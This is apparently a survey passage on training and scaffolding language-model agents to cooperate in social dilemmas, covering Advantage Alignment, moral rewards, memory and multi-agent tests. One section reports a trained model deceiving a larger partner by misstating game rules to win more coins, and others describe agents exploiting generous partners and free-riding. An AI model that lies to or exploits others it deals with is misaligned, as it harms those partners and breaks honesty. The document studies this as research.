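There appears to be no published experiment in which agents trained on rewards from a language model play a social dilemma with people, although a small or very recent one could easily have been missed. The closest is a trial by Kwon and colleagues, in which ten users watched a negotiating agent bargain with Bob but did not bargain with it themselves. They rated how well the agent matched their chosen style at 3.72 out of 5, against 1.56 for an agent trained in the opposite style. Comparisons with human players are recent even for agents trained on hand-written rewards. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, its 2025 experiment was the first to check learning agents in Cleanup against human players.

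People would make each of these methods harder to use. A reward that depends on the partner's payoff requires a number for that payoff, and for a person the designer has points or money at best. A reward that depends on conduct must work with partners who make excuses, change their minds or test what they can get away with. A planner can subsidize only the agents whose rewards it controls. An agent that learned to clean because each act of cleaning earned an extra 2 in training might well keep cleaning beside a person who gets no such bonus and has an incentive to keep collecting apples.

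## Training the language model itself on rewards from social dilemmas

In the work described so far, the language model wrote or set the rewards, and in most experiments small neural networks learned from them. Researchers can also have the language model play the games itself and use the rewards it earns to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Unlike the agents in Gathering and Cleanup, a language model already cooperates in some games before this training, and the rewards could strengthen or weaken that tendency.

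A useful agent must cooperate with partners who cooperate and stop helping partners who defect. The previous section showed that a fixed weight on the partner's payoff cannot produce both behaviors, so each training method below needs more than that.

### Three games for two players

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, built three games of ten rounds each.

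The simplest game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. It probably appears in the models' training data, so the prompt leaves out its name and calls the two moves A and B. The formula from the first section gives a threshold of 0.5 for the discount factor, and training uses 0.9 per round, so reciprocal cooperation can earn more than defection. With a fixed number of rounds, players could in theory defect in the last round and therefore in every earlier one, but Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length.

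In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. They simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If they claim more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims.

Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Each player has a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each of ten coins is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both claim coins at the same time. After the round, both see the hands and the claims, so each learns whether the other lied about their hand.

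If both players claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. If the player with the losing hand instead claims nothing, that player gives up 5 points and the partner gains 50, for a total of 100. Over many rounds, two honest and restrained players average 50 each, and two greedy players average 27.5. The partner gains ten times what the restrained player gives up, compared with twice as much in the running example, where a player gives up 1 for the partner to gain 2.

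### Ordinary reinforcement learning

Piche and colleagues first tried the standard approach, in which each player learns from its own reward alone. They used multi-agent GRPO, a version for several players of group relative policy optimization, a common method for training language models. It works as follows:

1. The researchers fix the random parts of a game, such as the hands, and have the model play that same game several times against a copy of itself.
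2. For each turn, they add up what the player earned from that round to the end, counting later rounds a little less.
3. They subtract the average of the same total in the other runs. The difference is called the advantage. If one run earned 10 and three others earned 6, 4 and 2, the advantage of the first is 10 − 4 = 6.
4. They adjust the weights so that text from turns with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and text from turns with a negative advantage less likely.
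5. They repeat this with new games.

All the runs in a group have the same hands, so comparing them removes the effect of luck in the deal. The procedure trains each player to increase its own points, without any mention of selfishness. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights and left the rest of the model unchanged.

They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all of them ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play. Training therefore eliminated the cooperative prior wherever it had been visible.

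In Trust-and-Split, the models kept reporting their hands truthfully and then claimed every coin. Honesty costs nothing when both players will claim everything anyway.

Defection probably takes over because the untrained models do too little to punish a greedy partner. If a partner's later moves barely depend on what an agent does now, the agent earns more in every round by defecting, and each update makes both copies slightly more likely to defect. Once both defect, a copy that went back to cooperating alone would earn even less. Larger models might keep cooperating for longer, but this kind of training gives them no incentive to do so.

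A cooperative model that receives no further training can also be exploited. Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, and trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to play Trust-and-Split against it. After about 50 updates, the small model began to pull ahead, and the gap kept widening. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it wrote that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore claim fewer coins, which GPT-OSS-120B did. In the published example, the large model's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility of deception. Training against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, had the same result, though they could afford only one run.

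Both victims were set to low reasoning effort, and a model that reasoned for longer might well notice that scissors do not beat rock. But the attack took only about 56 hours on a single graphics processor, and an agent that always responds the same way gives an opponent time to find its weaknesses.

### Advantage Alignment

To get cooperation that can defend itself, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Juan Agustin Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. It changes the number that multiplies each update. In ordinary training, agent 1's turn in round t gets a credit equal to its advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

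credit(t) = A₁(t) + β · γ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k)

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k.

- A₁(t) is how much better than usual agent 1 does from this round on. This is the selfish part.
- A₂(t) is how much better than usual the partner does from this round on, so it measures whether agent 1's present action comes with a gain or a loss for the partner.
- The sum adds up agent 1's own past advantages, with recent rounds counting most. It is positive if things have been going well for agent 1 and negative if they have been going badly.
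- γ is the discount per round, and β sets the strength of the whole term. With β = 0, only ordinary training is left.

Reciprocity comes from multiplying the past by the present. The added term changes the probability of an action like this:

| Agent's recent results | Action that helps the partner | Action that hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better than usual | more likely | less likely |
| Worse than usual | less likely | more likely |

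In the running example, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, if the agent did better than usual by 2 in the previous round, the credit for cooperating is −1 + 0.9 · 2 · (0.9 · 2) = 2.24, so training encourages it. If the agent did worse than usual by 2, the credit is −4.24 and training discourages it. The added term is zero in the first round because there are no earlier rounds.

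The mathematical justification assumes the partner is more likely to choose actions it expects to be rewarded. If the partner regularly gets good results after treating agent 1 well, it has a reason to do so. An earlier method, LOLA, learned tit-for-tat by calculating how the partner would learn in response, but its computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

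The formula uses agent 1's own results, with no direct record of what the partner did. In two-player games, the only kind Piche and colleagues tested, those results are a fair guide to the partner's behavior. But in a group of five, as in Cleanup, one member's free riding would also lower agent 1's results while agent 1 was dealing with someone else.

During training, the agent also played half its games against stored earlier versions of itself, so that it would not adapt only to its latest behavior.

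### How the trained agents fared

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated. Against a partner that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. The table gives the average payoffs per round in the other two games. In Split No-Comm, the always-cooperating and always-greedy players followed fixed rules. Trust-and-Split involves conversation, so the researchers trained its greedy players on their own reward and its cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards.

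| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator against greedy player | 68.3 against 141.7 | 17.5 against 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent against greedy player | 82.0 against 86.5 | 26.2 against 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent against cooperator | 134 against 102.7 | 44.9 against 37.1 |

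Against greedy players, the trained agents earned almost as much as they would have by being greedy themselves: 82.0 instead of 82.5 in Split No-Comm, and 26.2 instead of 27.5 in Trust-and-Split. When paired with each other, they earned much more than greedy players did. The method therefore meets both requirements, at least on average. However, the last row shows that the agents took advantage of partners who never retaliated, which is undesirable in an agent that may deal with generous people.

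The averages combine successful and failed runs. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. The pairs in the other six Trust-and-Split runs must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50.

Piche and colleagues then repeated the attack that had worked on GPT-OSS-120B. They froze each of the eight trained agents and trained a new model against it, rewarding the new model only for its own points. The new models found nothing to exploit and learned to cooperate, since cooperation earned the most points against an agent that retaliates. This is a harder test than playing against a fixed defector, because the opponent can search for weaknesses, but it shows only that one training method failed to find any.

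An untrained model with tit-for-tat described in its prompt played roughly that way in the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games, where the model has to work out what counts as defection. Training also failed when parts of the method were removed. Without the added term, all runs became greedy. Without older versions as opponents, the agents became greedy in Split No-Comm, and without the comparison between runs with the same hands, they learned almost nothing in Trust-and-Split.

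The formula includes A₂, so training requires the partner's rewards as well as the agent's. In use, the agent sees only what an ordinary player sees. A developer can obtain both sets of rewards by training copies of a model against each other, but usually cannot train this way against a competitor's agent or a person, because their rewards are unknown. The trained agent therefore has to apply what it learned from playing copies of itself to unfamiliar partners.

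The method also needs careful tuning. Piche and colleagues used a different β in each game, and found that if β is too large, an agent can increase the added term by harming its own results. All their successful agents were Qwen 2.5 models. When they applied the same settings to Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text.

An agent can influence a partner's learning for its own gain as well as for cooperation, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* treats as the goal. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language model agents with a different method. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two other games, the agents steered learning partners towards outcomes that gave the agents the highest rewards. In Stag Hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma, they steered partners towards outcomes that were good for both.

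### Rewarding the total

The cooperators in Trust-and-Split learned from the sum of both players' rewards, which turns the dilemma into a team game. With each other they averaged 49.9 out of 50, better than the agents trained with Advantage Alignment. Against greedy players, the cooperators earned 17.5 and their opponents 50.6. The cooperators would have earned 27.5 if they had been greedy too. They are exploitable because summing the rewards gives the partner's payoff a fixed weight of 1.

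A high total is also weak evidence that the agents have learned to help one another. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) designed a game in which each agent must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up a reward of its own. Malenfant optimized the instructions given to Muse Spark 1.1 for a score that combined all the agents' results, without changing the model's weights. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which agents paid to help each other fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

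The optimized instructions relied on a pattern in the game. The option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one, so the agents could avoid it without help. Team success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when the least valuable option was the unsafe one. Training the model's weights on a summed reward could plausibly go wrong in the same way. Malenfant's alternative is to replay each episode without the helpful act and give credit for the difference the act made.

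### Moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, wrote moral principles into the reward by hand. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and compared a selfish reward with utilitarian and deontological ones. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward encodes a duty not to defect against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. The agent loses a fixed amount ξ if it violates this duty and gets 0 otherwise. A combined reward adds this penalty to the agent's own payoff.

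We can infer much about whom each agent will help from the definitions alone. The following table applies them to the running example and shows how much better cooperating is than defecting in a single round.

| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 | −1 |
| Utilitarian | +1 | +1 |
| Deontological | +ξ | 0 |
| Own payoff and deontological penalty | ξ − 1 | −1 |

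The utilitarian reward is again a summed reward, so it leaves the agent exploitable. The deontological reward penalises defecting against a cooperator but does not cover defectors, so the agent's behaviour towards them depends on its prior and the habits it picks up in training. The combined reward, with ξ above 1, favours cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection. It meets both requirements in theory, and unlike Advantage Alignment it can be calculated without knowing the partner's payoffs.

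What an agent learns also depends on its training partners. Tennant and colleagues used tit-for-tat players, a second learning model, and partners that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. An agent that has learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat soon stops encountering defections, so it gets little practice in responding to them. The deontological penalty never applies against a partner that always defects, so the agent learns nothing from that reward.

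Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. Some of the moral strategies also carried over when they tested four other games with two players and two moves. They add caveats about the labels of the moves and the order of payoffs in the prompt, which matter because a model can learn to prefer a label without learning a principle. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to establish that the principle generalizes. That seems right, in particular because cooperating in a new game would not show that an agent can recognize a defector there.

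*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) rewards the agent's reasoning instead of its move. A second language model, the judge, scores the agent's explanation from 0 to 4, partly on whether it is consistent with deontological ethics and supports the chosen action. This score replaces the penalty in the reward, which still includes the agent's own payoff. Whether such an agent would retaliate against a defector depends on how the judge scores explanations for retaliating. Nobody has checked this judge's scores against human moral judgments.

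### Worked examples from economic theory

A designer who already knows what a good agent would do can train the model on correct answers instead of the game's rewards. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* partly does this by asking the model questions, such as what to play if its partner has chosen a certain move, and giving it 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The right answer depends on which solution the designer wants, such as Nash equilibrium or the greatest total welfare.

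Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, took the answers from economic theory. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, into two agents. The rational agent maximizes its own expected payoff. The moral agent maximizes

(1 − κ) · (payoff against the expected partner) + κ · (payoff if the partner used the agent's own strategy)

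with κ = 0.5. The second part expresses Immanuel Kant's idea of acting on rules that one could want everyone to follow. For each agent, Lu and colleagues generated 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before answering. Every example had different payoffs and contained the calculation as well as the best strategy.

They then tested the agents on six versions of this game. The table gives the average cooperation rates, along with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment.

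| | Moving first | After partner cooperates | After partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Rational agent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral agent | 98% | 89% | 6% |
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |

The moral agent meets both requirements in this game, which follows from the formula. If everyone cooperates first and answers cooperation with cooperation, nobody defects, so a rule of punishing defectors lowers nobody's payoff when everyone follows it. The agent can therefore be selfish towards a defector, but only if it sees its partner's move before choosing. If both players in the running example choose at the same time, the formula favours cooperation by 2κ − 1 whatever the agent expects its partner to do, which makes the moral agent as exploitable as one with a fixed weight.

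However, GPT-4o met both requirements before any fine-tuning. It was not sensitive to the payoffs, since it cooperated at nearly the same rate in all six versions. The moral agent's cooperation after a cooperative first move, by contrast, fell to 32% in the version with T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10. The moral agent was right to treat this version differently, because 2R is smaller than T + S, so a pair does better in total when one defects and the other cooperates than when both cooperate. This means the game is not a social dilemma by the definition of Leibo and colleagues.

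The rational agent erred both by defecting on every partner who had cooperated and by always cooperating when it moved first, even though its own stated beliefs implied that it would earn more by defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training set contained too many examples in which cooperating first was the best choice. With only 400 examples, a model can learn the most frequent answer instead of how to calculate the best one.

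They also had pairs of agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Competition would lead to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. The firms face a social dilemma because each gains by undercutting the other, but together they earn the most at the monopoly price. However, cooperation between them raises prices for customers. With a prompt that stressed competition, two moral agents often priced below 1.47, while the original GPT-4o stayed above it.

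That is good for customers, but the moral formula doesn't imply it. The formula counts only the players' payoffs, and a firm that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price should charge more than the competitive price. One possible explanation is that the fine-tuning also strengthened what GPT-4o already associated with moral behaviour, such as not overcharging people.

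## How an agent is built around a language model

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot see a grid, and it remembers nothing from one call to the next unless someone puts it in the new prompt. To make it a player, researchers write a program that describes the situation to the model, stores what happens and carries out the model's answer. They call this program scaffolding. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, write the whole agent as

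π = LLM(f(o))

where o is what the agent observes, f is the scaffolding and π is the resulting policy. The previous section was about changing the model's weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the question is what f adds.

### One decision, step by step

Much of the usual design comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). The researchers filled a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters, all run by the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They gave one character the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two days the characters passed on invitations, and five turned up at the right time. Park and colleagues wanted believable behaviour. The town didn't test cooperation, because the characters lost nothing by going to a party. Later researchers put similar agents into social dilemmas.

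One move from *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to SocialJax, shows how an agent's parts work together. OpenAI's model GPT-6-Sol controlled one of five agents in a version of Cleanup where agents need tools to remove waste and have to find out how to make them.

The scaffolding first sent the model a text description of the observation, with a map of the 11 × 11 cells in the agent's view, the agent's position, the tool it held and the available moves. No apples were in view. The agent had eaten six so far in that trial and had cleared no waste.

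Next, the scaffolding added memories. In Smallville, each character has a list of everything it has observed, which soon becomes too long for a prompt, so the scaffolding ranks the entries:

score = recency + importance + relevance

- Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the memory. It drops to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each memory when it is new. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8.
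- Relevance measures how close the memory's text is in meaning to the current situation.

The scaffolding rescales the numbers to between 0 and 1, adds them, and includes as many of the top-ranked memories as fit in the prompt. Because retrieving a memory resets its recency, the memory of a betrayal would keep a high recency score if the agent kept recalling it. OpenSocialJax instead always includes the last 15 steps, a summary of each earlier trial and the agent's own notes, without ranking them.

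Agents also need to draw conclusions from their memories, which Park and colleagues call reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the model receives the last 100 memories and proposes three questions about them. It then answers the questions from retrieved memories and stores the answers as new memories. A character called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he passed most often when he had no reflections, but chose a fellow researcher he had something in common with when he did. GPT-6-Sol did something similar to reflection at the end of the previous trial, when it condensed its notes into a few lessons.

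Those lessons included a guess about its partners. Agents C, D and E had each handled one stage of the cleaning, so the agent planned to harvest while they cleaned. By step 116 of the new trial, however, the orchard had no apples and all four other agents were standing in it. The agent's notes now included a recommendation to check the river, and its current goal was to walk to the bank and look for waste that its tool could treat.

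Finally, the model chooses an action. In OpenSocialJax it picks a numbered move and can edit one note. Concordia, a framework introduced in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), lets agents describe their actions in free text. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) explains that a second program, called the game master, reads what the agents attempt and states what happens as a result. The game master also uses a language model, but it can keep quantities such as an agent's money as fixed variables. This matters in a dilemma because payoffs have to depend on what players did, not on how well they described it.

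### Checking a guess about the partner

GPT-6-Sol's guess about its partners was an informal note that nobody checked. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, made the guess a separate step with a running score. The model writes a hypothesis about the partner in plain language, for instance that the partner always defects, and predicts the partner's next move from it. The scaffolding then updates the hypothesis's value V:

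V ← V + 0.3 · (r − V)

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once V passes 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis. Until then it uses its newest guess, while continuing to score up to five of the best earlier ones.

A hypothesis that starts at 0 and is always right passes the threshold on its fourth prediction, as its value rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. One wrong prediction lowers even a perfect value of 1 to 0.4. An agent built this way relies on a hypothesis only after several correct predictions and stops relying on it after one wrong prediction, which is useful against a partner who cooperates for a while and then starts to defect.

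Cross and colleagues tested the agent in Melting Pot, a collection of games in which agents meet partners they have not trained with. In its prisoner's dilemma, players walk around a grid and collect resources that stand for cooperation or defection. The agent, built on GPT-4, scored highest in five of ten scenarios and beat the other language model agents overall. One of those agents had the same prompts and planning but no hypotheses about partners, so the hypotheses probably explain the difference.

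The agent scored higher than every other method against tit-for-tat partners. It forgave some defections, whereas the other language model agents got stuck in alternating retaliation. It also played two kinds of partner that defected at first, and it defected until they switched to conditional cooperation, then cooperated. It therefore helped cooperators and withheld help from defectors, as Advantage Alignment agents learn to do, but its weights did not change.

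OPRE, a reinforcement learning method, still had the best overall score in the prisoner's dilemma. Cross and colleagues suggest that this is because fixed rules such as tit-for-tat do well in this game without any insight into the partner, and because GPT-4 navigated poorly, often crossing the map for resources it could have found nearby. The language model agent did better than OPRE in rock-paper-scissors and in a shared kitchen, where understanding the partner matters more. Cross and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and found that scoring the hypotheses helped, but they did this only in rock-paper-scissors, so it is unknown how much the scoring helps in a dilemma.

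### A program that plays without the model

Calling a model for every move takes a lot of compute, and a model that reasons well can still be bad at moving around. The alternative is to have the model write a program once, as in *Eureka*, but here the program is the policy rather than the reward function.

Gallego gave a model the rules of Gathering or Cleanup and asked for a function that takes the state of the game and an agent's number and returns a move. Ten agents then ran the same function for 1,000 steps. The model saw its code and the result, and wrote an improved version, three times over. In one condition the result was only the average reward per agent. In the other, the model also saw four social metrics, of which three matter here:

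- efficiency, the total reward of all agents per step
- equality, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and falls as their rewards diverge
- sustainability, the average time at which agents collect rewards, which is low if the apples run out early

In both conditions the instruction was to maximize the average reward per agent.

| Model and feedback | Gathering, efficiency | Cleanup, efficiency | Cleanup, equality |
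|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first attempt | 3.71 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reward only | 4.58 | 1.79 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reward and social metrics | 4.59 | 2.75 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first attempt | 1.85 | −1.01 | −3.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reward only | 3.47 | 1.14 | −0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reward and social metrics | 3.53 | 1.37 | 0.09 |

With Gemini, the social metrics raised efficiency in Cleanup from 1.79 to 2.75, or from 179 to 275 points per agent over the game. Each condition had only three runs and the results overlapped, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In Gathering, the metrics made almost no difference.

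Gallego's explanation is that opposite faults can produce the same score. In Cleanup, the group's reward rises with the number of cleaners up to a point and then falls. Suppose a program with two cleaners and a program with seven both earn 100 points per agent. The first needs more cleaners and the second needs fewer, but a model given only the score cannot distinguish them. The other metrics can differ between the two cases. With too few cleaners, the apples run out and sustainability is low. With too many, equality is low because cleaners lose 1 point for each shot while harvesters collect apples. In Gathering, most of the improvement comes from keeping agents out of each other's way, so the reward alone shows whether a change helped.

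The programs fit this explanation. The code Gemini wrote with the metrics sent more agents to clean as pollution rose and moved them to places where one shot would remove the most waste. In a program written from reward alone, only four of the ten agents ever cleaned, each at a fixed level of pollution.

However, all ten agents run the same code, which removes much of the dilemma. In the running example, two indistinguishable copies of a fixed program will always make the same move, so they get either 2 each or 1 each, and even a selfish programmer would choose cooperation. Numbering the agents lets the code give them different roles, but the model is still maximizing the average reward, which is the group's total divided by ten, so the remaining problem is mostly one of coordinating who cleans.

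The conflict would return as soon as the agents had different owners. In the program with fixed roles, agent 0 starts cleaning when waste covers more than 15% of the river, and six other agents never clean. Agent 0's owner could gain by replacing its program with one that only harvests. Gallego's comparison does not cover how the other nine agents would respond. The programs could also see the whole map, which players in Cleanup normally can't see. Code with that much access to a simulation can be written to tamper with it.

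### Hundreds of programs with different aims

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, gave the agents different programs. They asked three models to describe strategies in words, then had each model turn its own descriptions into code. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish attitude and half for a collective one, with four near-synonyms for each attitude. This produced 9,216 programs for three games. Because the models take no part once play begins, the researchers could run groups of up to 256 agents for 20 rounds. An owner could also read a strategy before using it.

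The "collective" programs differed across the three models. Willis and colleagues ran every program against all possible histories of a four-player public goods game. Collective programs from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated 68% and 67% of the time, but those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cooperated only 39% of the time. Gemini's typical collective program cooperated only if all three other players had cooperated in the previous round. Yet groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish programs did well in this game, while groups dominated by GPT's selfish programs earned almost the lowest total possible.

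The researchers then simulated 512 users, who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users with higher payoffs. The table shows the population after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare ranges from 0% (the lowest possible total) to 100% (the highest).

| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
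| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and cooperating means taking less.

Group size affects cooperation for two reasons. The public goods game doubles the pot, so a contributor gets back 0.5 of each unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance. If half of all users are collective, a collective user in a group of four has a one in eight chance that the other three are collective too, and cooperators in such a group earn enough to attract imitators. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of collective users.

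The design makes cooperation difficult. Agents see only how many players cooperated in the last round, so they cannot single out a free rider. They also cannot talk, and users care only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues present the result as a warning about where imitation leads when nothing else supports cooperation. It is more convincing as a warning than as a forecast.

### Longer memory

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that agents with a longer memory often cooperate less, even though reciprocity requires memory. They had seven open models play copies of themselves in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a Trust Game and the Traveler's Dilemma. After each round the game continued with a probability of 0.99, up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the agents this probability in the prompt and asked them to maximize their long-term reward.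 Between runs, they changed only how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some examples:

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 past rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 past rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75.4% | 4.0% |
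| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Trust Game | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 99.8% | 100% |

Tit-for-tat needs a memory of only one round, and with one round visible, every model cooperated at least 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. But Gemma 3 never contributed to the public good with one round visible, and did so 74% of the time with two. According to Liu and colleagues, longer histories reduce cooperation because a stray defection provokes retaliation, and both stay in the prompt for many rounds and lead to more defections. An agent that keeps reacting to old defections is playing something close to grim trigger.

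To test whether the length of the prompt had caused the drop in cooperation, researchers kept 80 rounds of the Trust Game in view but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the drop was caused by the content of the history. False memories are still not a good remedy, because an agent that cannot see its partner's defections cannot protect itself from them.

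Reasoning in writing before each move often reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 6.9% of the time in the Trust Game when it reasoned first and 100% when it gave only its decision. But the kind of reasoning matters. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on explanations from the public goods game that focused on future benefits. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma, which was not in its training data.

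They selected the explanations for their style, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate. It also played only against copies of itself, so the experiment does not show whether the fine-tuned model would stop helping a persistent defector.

### Learning from one trial to the next

The models in that study were fairly small or old by late 2026. OpenSocialJax tests newer ones, including GPT-6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also tests a different use of memory. Each team of five agents plays the same map five times, for up to 400 steps, and the agents carry what they learn from one trial to the next. They cannot talk, and the prompt tells each agent that only the apples it eats count towards its score. Guo and colleagues ran three maps per game for each of eight models.

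In the Cleanup game, memory helped agents learn the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 31% of its steps exploring in the first trial and 1% in later ones. In those later trials, its team got its first apple at step 47 on average, instead of step 157. Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first.

But the agents also learned that others would clean. In nearly every team, cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents over successive trials. In one team of GPT-6-Luna agents, one ate 39 apples without entering the river, while another cleared 49 cells and ate nothing. The agent that ate the apples noted afterwards that it could rely on the others to clean. Having fewer cleaners can be a sensible division of labour, so Guo and colleagues also measured how much waste each team removed. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning thoroughly and maintained their returns.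 Teams of four other models, including GPT-6-Sol, cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which suggests free riding.

The second game was a version of Harvest, where apples grow back only near other apples. Every team of every model stripped the orchard before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive longest and scored 13.5 points per agent, against 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for the rest. But from the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that leaving apples to regrow was not worthwhile, because others took them. Those others were copies of the same model, but two copies that are both willing to hold back can still give up if neither can tell that the other is willing.

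Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In Cleanup, the Claude agent did a growing share of the cleaning while two others almost stopped. The team did well, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In Harvest, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow and earned no more than the others.

The payoffs offer a simpler explanation of Claude's behavior than generosity in the first game and disillusionment in the second. To measure them, the researchers told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In Harvest, the selfish agents earned more whatever the others did. In this version of Cleanup, a lone cooperator among selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent in a group with no cooperators, because there are no apples without cleaning. An agent that cares only about its own score may therefore have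 reason to keep cleaning when too few others will, and to stop limiting its harvest when others are stripping the orchard.

### Meeting strangers

An agent that does well with copies of itself, or with partners its designers had in mind, may fail with others. The 2024 Concordia contest was designed to measure this. All 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and submitted only scaffolding, so differences between their agents came from f, not the model.

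The agents played in five kinds of story: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and a reality show with games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Teams could practise on public versions, but they had not seen the final scenarios or many of the partners before. In resident scenarios, copies of the submitted agent made up the majority and met a few outsiders, which tested whether the copies kept cooperating when they met defectors. In visitor scenarios, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others did things.

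The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Most of the others did about as well as it or significantly worse, so extra scaffolding can evidently lower an agent's score.

Before the contest, the organizers labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to need. Agents scored about 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios where they had to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. A prisoner's dilemma with numbered moves would reveal little about either skill.

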